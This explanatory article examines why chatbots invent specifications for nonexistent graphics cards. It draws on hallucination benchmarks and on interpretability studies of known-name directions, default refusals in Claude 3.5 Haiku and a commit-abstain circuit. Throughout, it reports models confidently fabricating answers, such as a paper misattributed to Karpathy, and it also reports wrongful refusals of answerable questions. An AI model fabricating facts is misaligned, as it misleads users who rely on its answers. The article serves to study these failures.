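The most accurate model in October was Claude Fable 5.1 on its maximum setting, with 68 per cent of answers correct and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The results below are calculated from these figures, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the company's description. They are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

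| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Out of every hundred questions, Claude answered about nine more correctly than Gemini and about 17 more incorrectly. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Claude, while someone about to spend $2,000 on a graphics card might prefer Gemini.

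A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but was not near the top for accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, 4 per cent, but was not among the top three for net score. Given that rate and a net score of at most 46, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly and declined, or only partly answered, most of the rest.

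## What happens inside a model when it declines or fabricates

On PhantomBench, Google's Gemma 3 made up answers about invented names more than four times as often as Gemma 2. Counting replies can't explain such a gap, so some researchers examine the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing its first token. Their experiments used athletes, films, research papers and reading passages, so their results apply to graphics cards only by analogy.

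A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Each of the model's layers adds to these lists. Inside a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. If a model declines to describe an imaginary card, something in those layers must have raised the score of a word such as "Unfortunately" above the scores of words that begin an answer.

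### Directions for known and unknown names

A single number in the hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. Patterns across many numbers often do, and researchers call these patterns directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large dictionary of directions:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a direction, and each a is the amount of that direction, which is never negative. Training penalises the network for using many directions at once, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any one token. Researchers can then work out what a direction represents by looking at the texts where its amount is above zero.

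In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two sizes of Gemma 2. They took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some of these labels are probably mistaken, because a model can correctly guess facts about an unfamiliar name.

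They then scored each direction by how well it separated the two groups:

separation score = share of known names with the direction − share of unknown names with the direction

A direction found in 80 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find directions that marked unknown names. They ranked each direction by its worst score across players, films, cities and songs, to find those that worked for every type of name. The highest-ranked directions were in the middle layers.

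These directions distinguished some real names from similar false ones. The known direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown direction on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown directions were active more often and the known directions less often. A real product released after the cutoff may therefore produce much the same signal as an imaginary one.

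### Steering refusals in Gemma 2

A direction that accompanies unknown names might have no effect on the reply. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues added extra amounts of it while the model was running, which is known as steering:

new hidden state = hidden state + α × d

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined some of them without steering. When they added the unknown direction, it declined nearly all of them. When they added the known direction, it declined slightly less often than it had without steering, and it also made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

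The steering was very strong, around twice the overall size of the hidden state. Steering can be crude, as its effects on one question show. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, though it had no reliable information about him. With steering at a strength of 200, the model replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it couldn't find him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although the dataset covers basketball, and at 1,200 its reply began with garbled text.

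A second experiment is better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could add the unknown direction. The model then declined far fewer questions, so it must have been using that direction, or something closely tied to it, when it declined without steering. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

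The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before Google's post-training, yet the directions they identified affected the chat version's refusals. The model seems to have learned to distinguish known from unknown names through text prediction alone, and post-training seems to have connected that distinction to declining to answer.

The unknown direction also interfered with the model's recall of facts. In later layers, certain attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. These heads gave less weight to unknown names, and adding the unknown direction to a known name reduced its weight too.

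But the model was poor at saying whether it knew a name. The researchers asked it questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no". Even for unknown names, the model leaned towards "yes", and steering changed this only slightly. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure that it knows a graphics card may therefore be a weak check, even if the model has an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar.

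### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering shows that a direction can change a reply, but not what normally switches that direction on or off. Anthropic's researchers traced these influences using a stand-in for the model, which replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them (described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). They then graph which features, roughly equivalent to directions, strengthen or weaken which others for one question. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they test it by changing the same features in the real model.

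In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a stand-in model with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked Haiku about the basketball player Michael Jordan and about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise.

When the model continued plain text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. In the graph for the chat reply, some features pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

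Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switched on the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be this model's default in a chat. Michael Jordan's name overrides this default by activating features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then replies "Basketball".

The researchers then changed the features directly.

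| Question | Change to the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Activate "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
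| Name one paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | A fabricated answer |
| Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually a refusal |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but the third does not. The "unknown name" features normally strengthen the "can't answer" group, so one might expect activating them to make the model decline. The other changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

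### When a familiar name unlocks an answer

The two questions about papers show how the mechanism can fail. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, the unmodified model replied that it could not confidently name a paper by him. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not co-write.

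Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. The model apparently recognised the name, and this suppressed the "can't answer" features even though it could not recall one of his papers. It then guessed a plausible one based on his field. When the researchers suppressed the recognition features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

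The model correctly recognised a real person but treated that as a sign that it could answer a particular question about him. The same mistake could occur with questions about real hardware. A chatbot might have plenty of information about a graphics card but none about the length of one manufacturer's cooler, and could still give a number because the card's name is familiar.

This is strong evidence that the mistake can happen, but it does not show how often the mistake causes fabrications. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and presented the ones that worked. Their graphs also leave out much of the model's computation, including what determines which earlier tokens the attention heads copy from.

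### Measuring the choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied more models and many more questions. Instead of starting from names, they measured each model's preference for answering just before it wrote the first token. Their commit-abstain margin is:

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

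A margin of zero or more counts as a preference for answering, and a negative margin counts as a preference for abstaining. Suppose a user asks how much memory the imaginary Corvid 900 has, and these are the leading candidates for the first token. The scores are invented.

| First token | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "32" | 9.0 | Answering |
| "It" | 8.2 | Answering |
| "I", as in "I don't know" | 7.0 | Abstaining |
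| "Unfortunately" | 6.4 | Abstaining |

The best answering token scores 9.0 and the best abstaining token scores 7.0, so the margin is 2.0. Models convert scores to probabilities exponentially, which makes the answering token e², or about seven, times as likely as the abstaining one. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token will answer, but one that samples from these probabilities will sometimes decline.

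Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the margin is also approximately a sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLPs, plus a constant. In this example, the constant might be 0.5, the earlier layers might add 4.0, and the later layers might subtract 2.5:

0.5 + 4.0 − 2.5 = 2.0

The later layers lower the margin in favour of abstaining, but they would have to subtract more than 4.5 to change the reply. In a real example from the study, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no definite answer, so its best answering token was about 26 times as likely as its best abstaining token.

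The measure depends on which tokens count as abstaining. The researchers used 17, including "I", "Sorry" and "Unknown", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The margin's sign matched whether the full reply was an abstention or an answer 97.6 per cent of the time. But "There is no such card" would count as an answer because it starts with "There", so anyone using this measure for questions about imaginary hardware would need a longer list.

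### Ten models on unanswerable questions

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten freely downloadable models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definite answer, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they are about a passage that does not contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, one of the documents needed to work out the answer is missing.

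The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average over all models and benchmarks was 0.811 and the lowest result was 0.640, so the models' internal scores contained information about which questions they could answer.

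The models often answered despite that information. On average, 27 per cent of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. But Qwen also leaned towards declining more of the answerable questions, 45 per cent compared with 25 per cent for Gemma.

The study counts a question as unanswerable if its benchmark labels it that way, and some of the labels are strict. One KUQ question asks whether simple measures could make it easier to monitor multiple sclerosis, and it is labelled unanswerable because it is an open research problem. Llama 3.2 3B answered that data sharing and patient engagement could help, which many people would consider reasonable. An invented price for a graphics card is a much clearer mistake, and the 27 per cent figure does not measure how often models make that kind of mistake.

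The same question shows how much one component can matter. The margin was 7.94, and a single MLP about 70 per cent of the way through the model contributed 8.27. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been:

7.94 − 8.27 = −0.33

The model would then have leaned slightly towards declining. Two later MLPs had already subtracted 2.29 and 2.73, but this was not enough.

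### Finding the components responsible

The researchers screened each model's attention heads and MLPs to find those that affected the margin most. They attached an adjustable gate to each promising component, which could reduce its output to nothing or leave it at full strength. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them, and recorded which gates resisted.

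A median of 5.2 per cent of a model's components resisted pressure to open or close their gates. The researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit. They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if it stayed closed under pressure to open. In all ten models, the commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. The researchers conclude that models build up a preference for answering, and that a later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse it.

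They tested how strong that push was by amplifying it. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent. Even multiplying it by 1,000 did not eliminate these answers, but amplifying the commitment-promoting components by similar factors almost eliminated wrongful refusals. The comparison is suggestive, though no model runs at anything near those strengths in normal use.

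The labels also don't always match what the components do. One component in the paper adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched the model from declining to answering on 31.7 per cent of questions and from answering to declining on only 3.4 per cent, so those components must have been contributing to abstention.

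There is therefore stronger evidence that models answer despite internal signs of a problem than that an early commitment to answering simply competes with later caution.

### What a small added classifier could recover

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from the circuit's individual contributions whether the model should answer. It was correct 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin, so the margin had not captured all the available information.

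Most of the classifier's gain came from reducing wrongful refusals, which fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. The published scores imply that wrongful answers fell only from 29.6 to about 25 per cent of unanswerable questions. For a buyer, such a classifier might do more to stop a chatbot declining questions about real cards than to stop it describing imaginary ones.

A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, at about 69 per cent. A rival method, HaMI, reached 79 per cent using whole hidden states instead of the circuit's contributions. So the useful signal is spread unevenly through the model, but researchers can find it without identifying this circuit.

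Because the classifier was trained on labelled examples, it may have learned what unanswerable questions look like as well as how the model responds to them. Its accuracy was highest, at 92 per cent, on KUQ, where questions about the future or unsolved problems may be easy to spot by their wording. It still improved every model's results on two benchmarks not used in training, by an average of 6.9 points. "How much memory does the RTX 5090 Ti have?" could be a harder test, because only the product name distinguishes it from a question about a real card.

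### Mistaken recognition or a weak warning

The Karpathy mistake and the commit-abstain results suggest different explanations for a fabrication, though the user would see a confident answer in both cases. In the Karpathy case, a familiar name suppressed most of the warning before it could affect the reply. In the cases that Nguyen and colleagues emphasise, the warning remained but the push towards answering was stronger.

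Ferrando and colleagues found more evidence that a model can have an internal signal of uncertainty and still answer. Among questions that an earlier Gemma chat model answered rather than refused, they found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction was active in reports of fires whose cause remained unknown and in a game announcement that listed its platforms as "TBA".

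Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to start from a different default: it declines until it recognises something, whereas the ten models in the later study seem to lean towards answering until later layers correct them. The models may really differ, or the difference may come from the questions. A MuSiQue question can be unanswerable because a document is missing, even if the model knows every name in it, so recognising names can't show whether the question is answerable. An imaginary graphics card is more like Michael Batkin, who is also made up, than like a missing document.

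Name recognition can't fully explain why a model declines or fabricates, even when the name is invented. On PhantomBench, GPT-OSS 20B usually declined to confirm that an invented event, work or place existed, but gave a location when asked where it was. The name was the same in both questions, so the form of the question must have affected the answer.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the warning is present but weak, a company could train the model to give it more weight, or add a classifier that detects it. If a familiar name has suppressed the warning, the classifier may have little to detect, and the company would have to improve how the model recognises names, perhaps by training it on made-up names that closely resemble those of real products.

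### How "RTX 5090 Ti" could pass as known

None of these studies tested a made-up model number, but their results suggest a possible reason why some models describe such products. A model receives "RTX 5090 Ti" as several tokens, perhaps "RTX", "50", "90" and "Ti", all of which are common in text about real cards. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads combine the parts of a name in the hidden state of its last token, where the known and unknown directions also appear. A familiar series, a plausible number and a common suffix might together activate the known direction, even though no card has the full name. This would weaken the "can't answer" signal, and the model would fill in likely specifications.

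Training could plausibly produce this mistake. Most names in that format in the training text belong to real cards, and facts about those cards usually follow. A model that learned to treat the format as a sign that it had facts to recall would therefore be right most of the time. It would be wrong about imaginary cards, which hardly ever appear in training.

A fabrication could also start when the model correctly recognises part of the name. Nvidia is a real company and GeForce is a real product line, just as Karpathy is a real researcher. Recognising either might be enough to suppress the warning, even if the model number itself registered as unfamiliar.

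Some evidence points against the hypothesis. "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" contain only familiar words, yet both activated Gemma 2's unknown direction. But a film title has one correct form, so changing its number almost always produces the title of a film that doesn't exist, whereas changing a digit in "RTX 4080" can produce the name of a real card, such as the RTX 4070 or RTX 4090. A language model may therefore have learned to treat unfamiliar film titles as unknown and unfamiliar model numbers as possibly real. PhantomBench also built its names from familiar parts, and some models declined to answer about most of them, so the hypothesis could be true of some models and false of others.

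### An experiment that could test it

A researcher could test the hypothesis on a freely downloadable model that already has sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma 2. The experiment would need dozens of names of each type below, all with similar token counts.

| Type of name | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real and well covered | RTX 4090 | Shows the normal signal for a known card |
| Imaginary, with familiar parts | RTX 4085 Ti | Tests the hypothesis |
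| Imaginary, with one familiar part | RTX Velmora | Shows whether the series name is enough |
| Imaginary, with unfamiliar parts | Quorvex Velmora | Shows the normal signal for an unknown card |
| Real, but released after the cutoff | RTX 5090 | Shows whether the model treats it like an imaginary card |

"RTX 5090 Ti" is no longer a good choice of imaginary name, because people have published rumours about it. The researcher should check that the imaginary names don't appear in the training data, or at least in a large public collection of similar text.

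Each prompt should begin with the name, followed by the question. A token's hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the signal at the end of the name would be the same whether the question was "Does it exist?" or "How much memory does it have?" Any difference between the replies would have to arise after the name. The researcher would record the known and unknown directions at the end of the name, then the commit-abstain margin, and finally the full reply.

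If the hypothesis is right, "RTX 4085 Ti" should activate the known direction almost as much as "RTX 4090" does, and "Quorvex Velmora" should not. That would still be only a correlation, so the researcher would then reduce the known direction for "RTX 4085 Ti" to its usual level for "Quorvex Velmora" and see whether the model declined. Using a level that occurs naturally would avoid the extreme strengths of the earlier experiments. Changing a random direction by the same amount would show whether any disturbance of that size had the same effect.

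The other possible results would be informative too.

| Result for "RTX 4085 Ti" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Known direction active; reducing it makes the model decline | Familiar parts cause mistaken recognition |
| Known direction active; reducing it changes nothing | The direction accompanies the mistake but does not cause it |
| Unknown direction active; margin positive | The warning is present but too weak |
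| Margin negative; the reply still contains specifications | The reply began cautiously and fabricated details later |

The researcher should also test the same change on questions about real cards. If reducing the known direction made the model answer that the RTX 4090 does not exist, the change would only have replaced one kind of error with another.

### Current chatbots

The only commercial model in the three studies is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may track their own knowledge in more sophisticated ways, but they did not test any. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and got similar improvements from the classifier. Both models are freely downloadable, so neither result shows what makes the leading chatbots of late 2026 answer or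 decline.

Those chatbots also differ in ways that affect the measurements. Many write out their reasoning before the reply, so their first token may not indicate whether they will answer. If they search the web, a page about the RTX 5090 SE could make the imaginary card look familiar, regardless of what the model learned in training.

Outsiders can't run these experiments on a model without access to its hidden states, which companies generally keep private for their most advanced systems. In Artificial Analysis's tests, for example, Gemini 4 Argon had a far lower hallucination rate than the earlier Gemini 3 Flash. Google may have improved how the model recognises gaps in its information, made it act more readily on the same signals, or taught it to decline more often, but test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.
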